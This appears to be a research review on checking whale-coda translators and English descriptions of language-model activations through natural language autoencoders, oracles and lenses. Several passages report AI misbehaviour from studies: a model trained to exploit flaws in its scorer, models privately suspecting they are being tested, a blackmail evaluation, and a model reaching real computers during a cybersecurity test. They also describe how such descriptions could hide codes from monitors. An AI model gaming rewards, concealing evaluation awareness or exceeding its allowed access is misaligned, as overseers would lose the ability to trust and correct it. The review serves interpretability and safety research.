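*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to check a translator, if one is built, from its English output alone. The translator translates each turn of an exchange without access to the others. A language model then compares the translated turns in their true order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the version that makes more sense. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the true order, so guessing gives 0.5.

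The test depends on translating each turn separately. A program given the whole exchange can invent a coherent story, but if it is given only one turn at a time, it cannot easily make its inventions fit together. GPT-3.5 invented a fluent passage about wild animals and the people of the forest when given a Wikipedia article in Santali, an Indian language, about a railway line in Patna.

A score of 0.5 doesn't prove that a translator is bad. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?", which makes equal sense in any order. If codas are like that, even the mermaid's translations would score about 0.5.

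They tried the test on languages where they could check the answers. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated the opening paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little online text. GPT-5 judged the order of the translated paragraphs. On English paragraphs, it picked the original order 96% of the time. For comparison, GPT-4 rated each translation from 0 to 100 against the English version of the article.

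The researchers also had GPT-5 invent ten alien languages and matching cultures. Speakers of one language communicate by rearranging organs that orbit their bodies. The table shows the correlation between the shuffle scores and the ratings against a reference, where 1 is perfect.

| What the scores describe | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Each translator, averaged over texts | 0.96 | 0.78 |
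| Each language, averaged over translators | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single articles, the correlation was only 0.54. Some of the difference arises because averaging removes noise. For instance, the English articles are not exact translations, which adds noise. But each high correlation is also based on only ten to fifteen points.

These results support using the test to rank translators of human languages, but they are weaker evidence for using it on whale codas. For the alien languages, every translator received a description, at least 67,000 characters long, of the language and its speakers, and nobody has a comparable description for codas. GPT-5 also wrote the alien texts and their English versions, was one of the translators, and judged the order, so its own tendencies may have made the texts easier to put back in order.

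### Fluent, coherent and false

A false translator can pass the shuffle test if it captures anything that changes in a regular way over an exchange. Paradise and colleagues give the example of texts whose segments begin with rising numbers, where a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly. They add that anyone who read the output would notice the problem.

The fault might be harder to notice with codas. A translator could turn rubato, the gradual drift in coda durations, into "I'm at 700 metres", "I'm at 730 metres" and "I'm at 760 metres". The judge would probably prefer the true order even if every statement were false. The translator could similarly turn ornaments, which are more common at the start and end of a whale's run of codas, into greetings and farewells.

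Researchers could measure this risk by writing thousands of translators with arbitrary vocabularies and keeping the one with the highest score. A serious candidate would have to outscore it on new recordings. This test matters more if they also train translators on the score, because training would select for any vocabulary that scores well, even an arbitrary one.

Paradise and colleagues see the test as a way to avoid playback, at least in the early stages. In a simplified calculation, they suppose that one playback uses as much of the budget as 2,400 observations. A translator learned from observations at a quarter of the budget would then score at most about 0.05 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one learned from playbacks. That difference is on whatever measure the researchers choose. If they chose the shuffle score, the calculation would show that observation can produce coherent output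 on a smaller budget, but not that the output is true.

### Aligning the embeddings of separate models

The closest counterpart in neural networks has worked much better. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models may give the same passage completely different numbers, but passages that get similar lists from one model mostly get similar lists from the other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced a method called vec2vec that uses this overlap to translate one model's embeddings into another's.

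They trained vec2vec on embeddings of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other. A discriminator, like the one in the coda generator, pushes the translations to look like real embeddings of the target model. A further term in the loss keeps the similarities between embeddings consistent, which is the idea behind matching the two tables. Another requires that translating an embedding *x* there and back returns it almost unchanged:

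‖*F*₂(*F*₁(*x*)) − *x*‖² should be small.

This last check cannot show on its own that a translation is correct, because a dictionary that swaps "boat" and "sea" in both directions passes it. Matching the overall distributions is not enough either. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025), which deals with problems such as turning photos into sketches, reports that extra structure in the translator can make the contents match. In an experiment with one pair of models, removing either the there-and-back term or the similarity term reduced vec2vec's performance to roughly chance.

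Jha and colleagues tested the method by translating an embedding and ranking 8,192 real embeddings in the target space by their distance from the translation. A random ranking would place the correct embedding at about 4,096 on average. The ranges below cover different pairs of models.

| Test | Right one ranked first | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Text models, passages like those in training | 82–100% | 1–5 |
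| Text models, medical records | 1–100% | 1–1,414 |
| To or from CLIP, trained partly on images | 0–72% | 4–3,233 |

Three of the five text models are built on the same base model, BERT, and their embeddings match almost perfectly without any translation. Only the other pairs really test vec2vec, and it succeeded on them with familiar text. Its failures are easy to miss from average cosine similarity alone. From the model GTR to E5, translated embeddings of medical records had an average similarity of 0.82 with the right embeddings, but the right one ranked first only 1% of the time.

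The method needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, cutting one model's data from a million embeddings to 50,000 lowered the rate of first-place matches from 92% to 81%. With 10,000 embeddings, slightly more than the number of codas Sharma and colleagues had, the rate fell to 1%.

Training vec2vec was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that vec2vec stayed at or near chance for five of ten directed pairs of models, and notes that researchers cannot tell which run was best without paired data. The paper's own method made almost no errors on the same ten pairs, so the shared structure can be found, at least between models of English text.

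### The dispute over convergence

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain why separately trained models develop similar representations. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. Jha and colleagues take their results as strong evidence for a version of this hypothesis limited to models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective.

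Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that part of the evidence came from the size of the models. Longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance when the test set is small. Deeper models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the entire analysis, and set a threshold *t* that shuffled data rarely exceed. If *s* is the original score and 1 the maximum, then

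calibrated score = (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or zero if *s* is below *t*.

A large model with a score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 gets 0.17. A smaller model with a score of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1 gets 0.22, so it ranks higher despite its lower score.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text. For a standard measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a local measure, it stayed near 0.85. The local measure takes an image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and counts how many of their captions are among the ten nearest to the image's own caption in the language model. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian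 Representation Hypothesis.

The dispute has continued. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement weakens, both locally and globally, as researchers require similarities to match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed the global trend because it works on the best match among all layers. In the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right. Shuffling the pairs is clearly necessary, but the result depends on how one uses the shuffled scores.

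Translation between models may not require the stronger hypothesis. The Welsh example used only which animals were linked, not distances, and overlapping neighbourhoods could work similarly if they were irregular enough. A single rotation of the whole space requires a closer match between the two spaces, but with paired data it can sometimes work well even across different kinds of data. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), one scaled rotation found the matching chest X-ray or radiology report in nearly 80% of cases, while a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs did no better than chance. Finding the right rotation without pairs is harder.

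### One side has to be known

Matching *dak* with "sea" is informative because we already know what "sea" means. If the other table had listed three more unknown words, the same arithmetic would have paired one unknown word with another. Likewise, a perfect map between two models' activations would show that both models make the same distinctions, but not what those distinctions are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that convergence may only show that models develop similar useful structures. To say what those structures represent, we would also have to know how each system uses them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models might even share a distinction that people have no word for.

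Jha and colleagues understood one side of the translation, because they could run the target model on any text. They translated embeddings of 50 company emails and passed the results to a program that turns embeddings back into text. For some pairs of models, the resulting text revealed something about the contents of as many as 80% of the emails.

Matching EC1's codas with another clan's would not tell us what either clan's codas mean, because both codes are unknown. But if biologists later found that one clan makes a particular coda before diving, the matching would suggest which coda to test in the other clan.

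Successful communication isn't proof of a correct translation either. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility of two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. *Translating Neuralese* guards against this in its driving game by testing separately whether a translated message leads to the right beliefs and whether the players can cooperate. The researchers can test beliefs because they know what the speaker saw. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, also has a known language on one side, but its descriptions can be fluent and wrong, as GPT-3.5's account of the Patna railway was.

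## Checking English descriptions of activations

Researchers have several tools for describing activations in English. Some only list words, while others use a language model to write whole paragraphs, which are easier to read but can include information that was not in the activation.

### Lenses and labels

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model converts its final activation into a score for every token it knows. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an activation *h* from an earlier layer, as if there were no layers left:

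token scores = *W* · norm(*h*)

*W* is the model's own table of weights for this step, and norm is the rescaling the model does first, so the lens needs no training. When nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2, the top-scoring tokens tended to move towards the model's actual prediction from layer to layer.

An earlier layer may store information in a form that later layers still have to convert. Wes Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to allow for this. It measures how small changes in an activation affect what the model writes later, averaged over many texts. Suppose the final layer scores "rabbit" by its first number and "the" by its second, and a middle layer contains (1, 4). The logit lens gives "the", but if the layers in between usually swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens gives "rabbit". As Pierucci and colleagues point out, the Jacobian lens covers only the part of the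 model's activity that can influence its words.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by intervening on the model's representations. Anthropic reports that once "France" appears among the words the lens finds, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked all such representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities. *J-Space*, an explainer by outsiders, describes a case in which blocking them disrupted explicit reasoning about Spanish but not automatic processing of it. This is good evidence that the representations behind these words affect what the model does. But a list of words doesn't show how the words relate. For example, "France" and "capital" would fit either a question about Paris or a story about an investor.

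Automated labeling starts with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many such features from a one-layer language model. Labels written by a language model can predict where each feature is active, but Heap and colleagues found that labels for the features of random networks can too.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Adam Karvonen and colleagues made theirs by training a copy of the model on questions with known answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that some questions were about a hidden instruction to the model, some asked for a yes-or-no classification, and others asked for the tokens just before or after the activation.

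Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on tasks unlike those in its training. It even recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model. This test is harder than many because the secrets appeared nowhere in the conversation. Denamganaï cites Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that existing benchmarks for such tools could be solved from the text alone, and that the tools often reported information stored in the describing model rather than in the model being described.

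The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

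### There and back through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted descriptions that did not depend on anybody asking the right question. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short English description *z*. The reconstructor, *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. In Denamganaï's notation, training minimises the average of

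1 − cos(*R*(*z*), *h*),

where cos is cosine similarity. If the activation is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. A reconstruction of (8, 6) would have the same loss, because only direction counts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write the loss as a squared distance between activations scaled to length 1, which is exactly twice as large (0.08 here), so it rewards the same thing.

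Both models needed a warm start before this training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the guesses. During the training itself, the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation and got a higher reward for those that led to better reconstructions. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from its starting point. The share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions explained rose from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8.

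Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the objective does not require descriptions to be readable or true. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

### The developers' evidence

The developers tested autoencoders for three Claude models on five tasks for which they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly (for example, from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6). The developers acknowledge that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these tests don't show that the descriptions add anything beyond the text.

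The better evidence comes from cases where the developers independently confirmed something the descriptions suggested. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The developers suspected faulty training examples, and they found some with a prompt translated into English and a response still in the original language.

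The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether this changed the model's behaviour. In one test, Opus was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with the related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme about a mouse.

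As with concept injection, the vector may have just promoted the word itself, so another experiment is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation produced more odd numbers than shifting the activation in a random direction, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, a random direction is a weak control, and the original behaviour was so brittle that it did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

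The developers mainly want to use the descriptions to audit models before release, for example to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of replies had such a description, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The same was true of 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the developers made the prompts more realistic. But in a test of whether Opus would resort to blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions mentioned it. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a stated suspicion did not mention it.

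In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model misbehaved. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an autoencoder could find this cause without the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. I think this is strong evidence that the autoencoder is useful, but weaker evidence that its verbaliser was reading activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it may have drawn on information its own weights held about those flaws.

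Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The developers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

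### Exchanging Paris and Rome

A good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. Suppose an autoencoder describes the activation for "The Colosseum is in the city of" as "a landmark in Rome", and the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original activation. Suppose we then swap "Paris" and "Rome" in every description, and have the reconstructor swap them back before it does anything else. The description is now "a landmark in Paris", which is false, but the reconstructor produces the same activation as before, so the cosine similarity is still 0.9.

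This works for every activation, so the average score doesn't change either. But anyone who reads the descriptions now gets the wrong city whenever Paris or Rome comes up. If σ stands for the exchange, σ⁻¹ for undoing it, and ∘ for "applied after", then

(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*.

Denamganaï proves that the same holds for any reversible relabelling of the descriptions, even one that replaces each description with an unrelated text. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions, because the score doesn't measure whether the two models use words as the reader does.

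Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a code that swapped Paris and Rome would pass all three tests, since paraphrases and translations would normally keep both names. To catch it, researchers would have to compare the descriptions with the original text or give them to a reconstructor from a different autoencoder.

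There is no sign that real autoencoders swap cities in their descriptions, and the warm start makes it unlikely. Denamganaï's proof concerns what a reconstruction score can rule out. It does not establish whether better reconstructions tend to come with more accurate descriptions in practice.

Zhang and Turner's experiments suggest that descriptions need not be accurate to explain the variation in a model's activations. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start, and for the other they asked Claude to make every statement in the warm-start text false. By the end of training, the two explained almost the same share of variation, 0.70 and 0.68. But a language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims to be plausible, and only 0.7% of the second one's. Training had also made the first one less accurate, lowering its share of plausible claims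 from 21% to 7.6%.

One likely reason is that a few true words are enough. Even Claude's false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that Zhang and Turner trained on only the paragraph about the end of the text still reached 0.67.

Training did remove useless text. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, and it disappeared within the first 12% of the later training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and when it does, the objective doesn't penalise the verbaliser for keeping it.

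### The right conversation and the wrong claim

Denamganaï also directly measured what one can learn from the descriptions, using the public autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The test used one activation from near the end of each of 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma.

A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation's topic and genre, and of what the user and the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For instance, "a reality-shifting adventure" became "a time-traveling adventure". A second language model, the judge, read the autoencoder's description and chose the account that followed from it.

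The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, so guessing should give 0.5. But an edited sentence can sound slightly off, which gives the judge a clue that has nothing to do with the description. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with the description of a different conversation and used the result as a floor, rescaling the score much as Gröger and colleagues did:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

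For Qwen, the judge scored 0.563 with the wrong description and 0.615 with the right one, which is 12% of the way from 0.563 to a perfect score of 1. Comparing the right description's score with chance instead would have made the gain look about twice as large.

An easier test used true accounts of other conversations as the wrong answers, so the judge only had to identify the right conversation. The table gives the gains for Qwen. "Reworded" means that Denamganaï paraphrased the true account and left the false ones unchanged. The third method compares accounts with the description by running both through the reconstructor. The linear probe in the last row is a simple model trained to predict the content of a conversation from an activation.

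| Method | Right conversation | Close false accounts | Close false accounts, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the full conversation | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Judge with the description | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor with the description | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

The descriptions were thus quite good for identifying a conversation but poor for telling what was true of it. The judge did somewhat better for Gemma, gaining about 25% against close false accounts, but this was still far less than with the full conversation. The reconstructor's 18% came from the original wording of the true accounts, since it fell to almost nothing when they were reworded. A small model trained to check whether one text implies another gained little from the descriptions on either test, though it did well with the conversations themselves.

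Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently invented a similar autoencoder, had seen the same contrast. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as evidence that the round trip was working, not that the descriptions were good.

A private code doesn't seem to explain the failure. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did. With Gemma's descriptions in their original wording, Gemma's reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, so Gemma's describer and reconstructor may share some conventions. But the judge still did better on Gemma's descriptions than on Qwen's.

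Some of the detail may have been missing from the activations themselves. A single activation near the end of a reply might not record whether an adventure involved time travel, and the linear probe did not recover much either. The comparison with the full conversation is also a little unfair, because a model that read the conversation had already removed the false accounts it could not reject. I still don't think the descriptions are good enough for practical use, because somebody who relies on them to find out what happened in a conversation will miss most of the differences that matter, wherever the information was lost.

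The other tools did no better overall. On Gemma, the judge gained at most 19% with an activation oracle's answers in place of the descriptions, and at most 7% with the logit lens. But Denamganaï gave the oracle only the request "Describe this text". It might do better with the specific questions it was trained to answer.

### The missing hint

If the conversation already answers a question, one can read the conversation instead of a description. Denamganaï proves that in this case a description cannot contain more information about the answer than the conversation does. Descriptions would be more valuable for questions about the model's own processing, so a further experiment tested whether they could show that a hint had caused the model's answer.

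The models answered multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of code that revealed the expected answer. If a model switched to the suggested option, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï gave the same hint in favour of the option the model had already chosen by itself. In both cases, the transcript contains a hint naming a letter, and the model answers with that letter. Telling the two cases apart requires the run without a hint, which the judge never saw.

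In this design, the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others often pointed to the right one. A judge with knowledge of the subject could therefore do well without any information about the model. To address this, Denamganaï also scored the cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option.

A linear probe trained on labelled examples partly distinguished the two cases using the activation just before the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma at that position mentioned a hint. No method that used the descriptions gained more than 8% in predicting whether the hint had caused the answer, and neither the oracle nor the logit lens helped.

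The probe had an advantage because it was trained on examples of what it had to detect. Denamganaï also chose this position because the probe did best there out of nine positions tested on Qwen. At the end of the hint, the descriptions reflected the hint's content whether or not it changed the answer. A user who read descriptions at several positions would have learned that there was a hint, which the prompt already shows, but not whether it had changed the answer.

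The cosine objective may help explain the omission. Suppose an activation is (10, 1), and only the second number shows whether the hint mattered. A description that leaves this out might lead to a reconstruction of (10, 0), which still has a cosine of 0.995 with the original. The verbaliser can write only a few sentences, and one about the hint would barely increase the cosine.

### A lineup for whale translations

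A program that translated codas into English and back could fail in the same way. If it swapped "dive" and "surface" throughout, it could still reproduce the codas perfectly, and the English would be just as fluent. The program might also pass the shuffle test, since false translations can be coherent.

Matching a translation to the right exchange would not show that the translation is accurate either. Codas contain cues to the individual, the unit and the clan, so a translator could give each whale its own phrase. Anyone who knew the phrases could then match translations to recordings, even if every statement in the translations was false.

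A translator should instead be tested on whether its translations help people reject accounts that are close but wrong. Suppose that tags and drones show a whale diving after an exchange while its calf stays with a companion. Researchers could write a true account of this and several false ones, in which the calf dives too, the companion dives instead, or nobody dives. A judge who sees only the translation would try to pick the true account. The floor would be the judge's score when given translations of other exchanges between the same whales, so that a translator could not beat it just by identifying the whales. The translator would have to work from the codas alone, because it could otherwise copy the answer from the tag data.

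The whales may not have been exchanging codas about the dive, so a low gain would not prove the translation wrong. A high gain on new recordings would be much stronger evidence for the translation, although the codas might still contain only cues to what the whales were about to do. The test also covers only differences that researchers can observe and have thought to include in a false account.

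## Representations for which humans have no concept

An English description of an activation may be wrong because the program that wrote it made something up, or because English has no words for what the activation represents. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that language models may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, and call these xeno-representations. This is a stronger claim than saying that models contain information or ideas that are new to people, since people could understand those once somebody explained them. Pierucci and colleagues are particularly concerned that safety tests, which look for things people can name, such as deception, might miss behaviour that depends on a distinction nobody has named.

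They cite sperm whale codas, along with birdsong and dolphin calls, as a precedent for studying a code's structure before its meaning. But this doesn't show that we will be unable to understand the meaning. Codas might mean something as ordinary as "I'm here", which people could understand without a new concept.

### What the proposal claims

Pierucci and colleagues define three sets. M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately match to their own concepts, such as refusal or sentiment. X is the rest:

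X = M \ H

If a model used four distinctions and people understood three of them, X would contain the fourth, but it would be empty if people understood all four. The definitions don't determine whether X is empty for any real model.

Researchers studying representations for which humans have no concept need to distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. They have identified a representation when they can locate it, tell when it is active and change it with predictable results, and they have interpreted it when they can say what it represents. They can do the first without the second, just as an electrician can find the unmarked switch that starts a distant motor without knowing what the motor is for.

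Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate:

- Researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
- Interventions on it have specific, reproducible effects, compared with matched controls.
- Descriptions of it in human terms are weak or unstable, while the structure itself is stable.

The first two criteria are sensible for any representation. The third is meant to identify representations that humans can't interpret, but a badly isolated feature can also meet it. Suppose a model has one direction for legal contracts, (1, 0), and another for French, (0, 1), and a sparse autoencoder finds only a mixture of the two, (0.6, 0.8). The mixture has a strength of 3 for an English contract with activation (5, 0), and 4 for a French recipe with activation (0, 5). It is active for either kind of text, and adding it makes the output both more legal and more French.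 One person might label it "formal documents" and another "European languages". The mixture meets all three criteria, even though people have concepts for both of its parts.

The paper reports no experiments. Near the end, Pierucci and colleagues list xeno-representations that they call hypothetical. The first, the "echoid", makes distant tokens more likely to share a feature of their spelling. They note that people could describe this completely, which would seem to put it in H. A stranger entry is a group of internal states that the model treats as interchangeable, though nobody can find what they have in common.

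Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems of arithmetic can't prove. One can average any two activations, so there is always a midpoint. They accept that its existence is interesting only if the model does something systematic with it.

They discuss one real case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached real computers during a cybersecurity test but repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. They explicitly do not count this as evidence of a xeno-representation. It is a reason to doubt that a model's stated reasoning fully explains its actions, but those actions may still depend on ordinary concepts.

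### More properties than descriptions

The mathematical part of the paper is about properties of a network's internal states, where a property is any set of states. For example, the set of states whose first number is above 2 is a property, and so is a collection of states that nobody has any reason to group together.

A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, so we can list all possible descriptions in order of length. If activations can vary continuously, however, no list can contain every property of activation states. For any list of properties, we can pick a different state for each one and define a new property that includes each of these states exactly when the corresponding property leaves it out. The new property differs from every property on the list. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have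 no description.

This is correct, but it is equally true of a thermostat. There are more sets of temperatures than descriptions, yet a thermostat uses only one set, such as "below 19°C". Pierucci and colleagues make the same qualification, noting that most properties are arbitrary and that a property counts as a representation only if the model reliably tracks and uses it. They write that it is an empirical question whether trained models use any representations that people can't describe.

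They also give a version for real networks, which store numbers with limited precision. If there are *N* possible states, there are 2^*N* properties. Four numbers that can each be 0 or 1 have 16 possible states and therefore 65,536 properties. You can describe any property by listing the states that have it, but for a large model the list would be too long to write out. In this version, the gap is between properties that have short descriptions and those that don't.

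Applying the argument to models raises a further problem. Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a description, and a network is itself computer code. If a later layer responds whenever some combination of numbers exceeds 2, the weights that compute this combination, together with the threshold, describe the property exactly. Every property that a real network computes therefore has a finite description, not much longer than the network's own files, so the network could not be using a property that has no description.

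A description consisting of billions of weights doesn't help anybody understand the property. People would need to shorten it to something they can understand, and counting properties can't show whether that is possible.

### Searching with human labels

Researchers keep finding familiar representations, such as sentiment, truth and refusal, even though many others may be possible. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. Their explanation is that researchers mostly look for human concepts. Somebody has to label examples to train a probe, and usually has to choose two contrasting sets of texts to build a steering vector. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, likewise observe that these methods typically map a model's internals onto everyday psychological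 categories.

Probing a network only for human concepts does bias the search. Probes for 200 human concepts can find at most 200, whether the network has no other representations or a million. We therefore can't use such a search to estimate how many of the network's representations have no corresponding human concept, or as evidence that any exist.

The bias also doesn't seem to explain every case in which researchers find human concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. The researchers also used a method that divides activations into recurring factors without labels, and found several that people could interpret. So some human concepts turn up even when neither the training nor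 the search includes them.

People still had to decide which of those factors they recognised, and they are more likely to write about the ones they did. For a fairer count, researchers would first select features for their stability and causal effects, then try to describe every one and report how many attempts failed. They should include features from a random network as a control, since Heap and colleagues found that these can get convincing labels too.

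Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a failed search for human concepts as the discovery of alien ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used probes to look for six concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but was typically 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the later representations as "alien". But the later layers have to choose a move, and they may discard information about the centre once it is no longer needed. They could also represent human concepts that none of the six probes would have detected, such as "the bishop should go to g5".

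### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

A better approach is to find something unfamiliar in a network and try to teach it to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that humans lack, including new ways of using familiar ideas, so their target is broader than X.

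AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction in the activations along which the preferred positions scored higher at each step. This search needed no human labels, but it produced many directions that were either familiar or useless. Two filters removed most of them:

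- To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether they could rebuild its direction more accurately from activations for AlphaZero's games than from activations for human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

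The novelty test is indirect. A direction might be less common in human games because people avoid the positions where it matters, even if they would understand the idea.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

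| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts above imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

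The grandmasters also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The earlier versions of AlphaZero learned more from a concept's positions than from random ones. But training on the concept's positions also made them better at random positions, so it may just have improved their chess in general. One could check whether the grandmasters learned the concepts by teaching each of them half of the concepts and testing them on the full set. Looking for stranger moves should raise scores on every concept, while learning the concepts should mainly raise scores on those taught.

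One position illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here.

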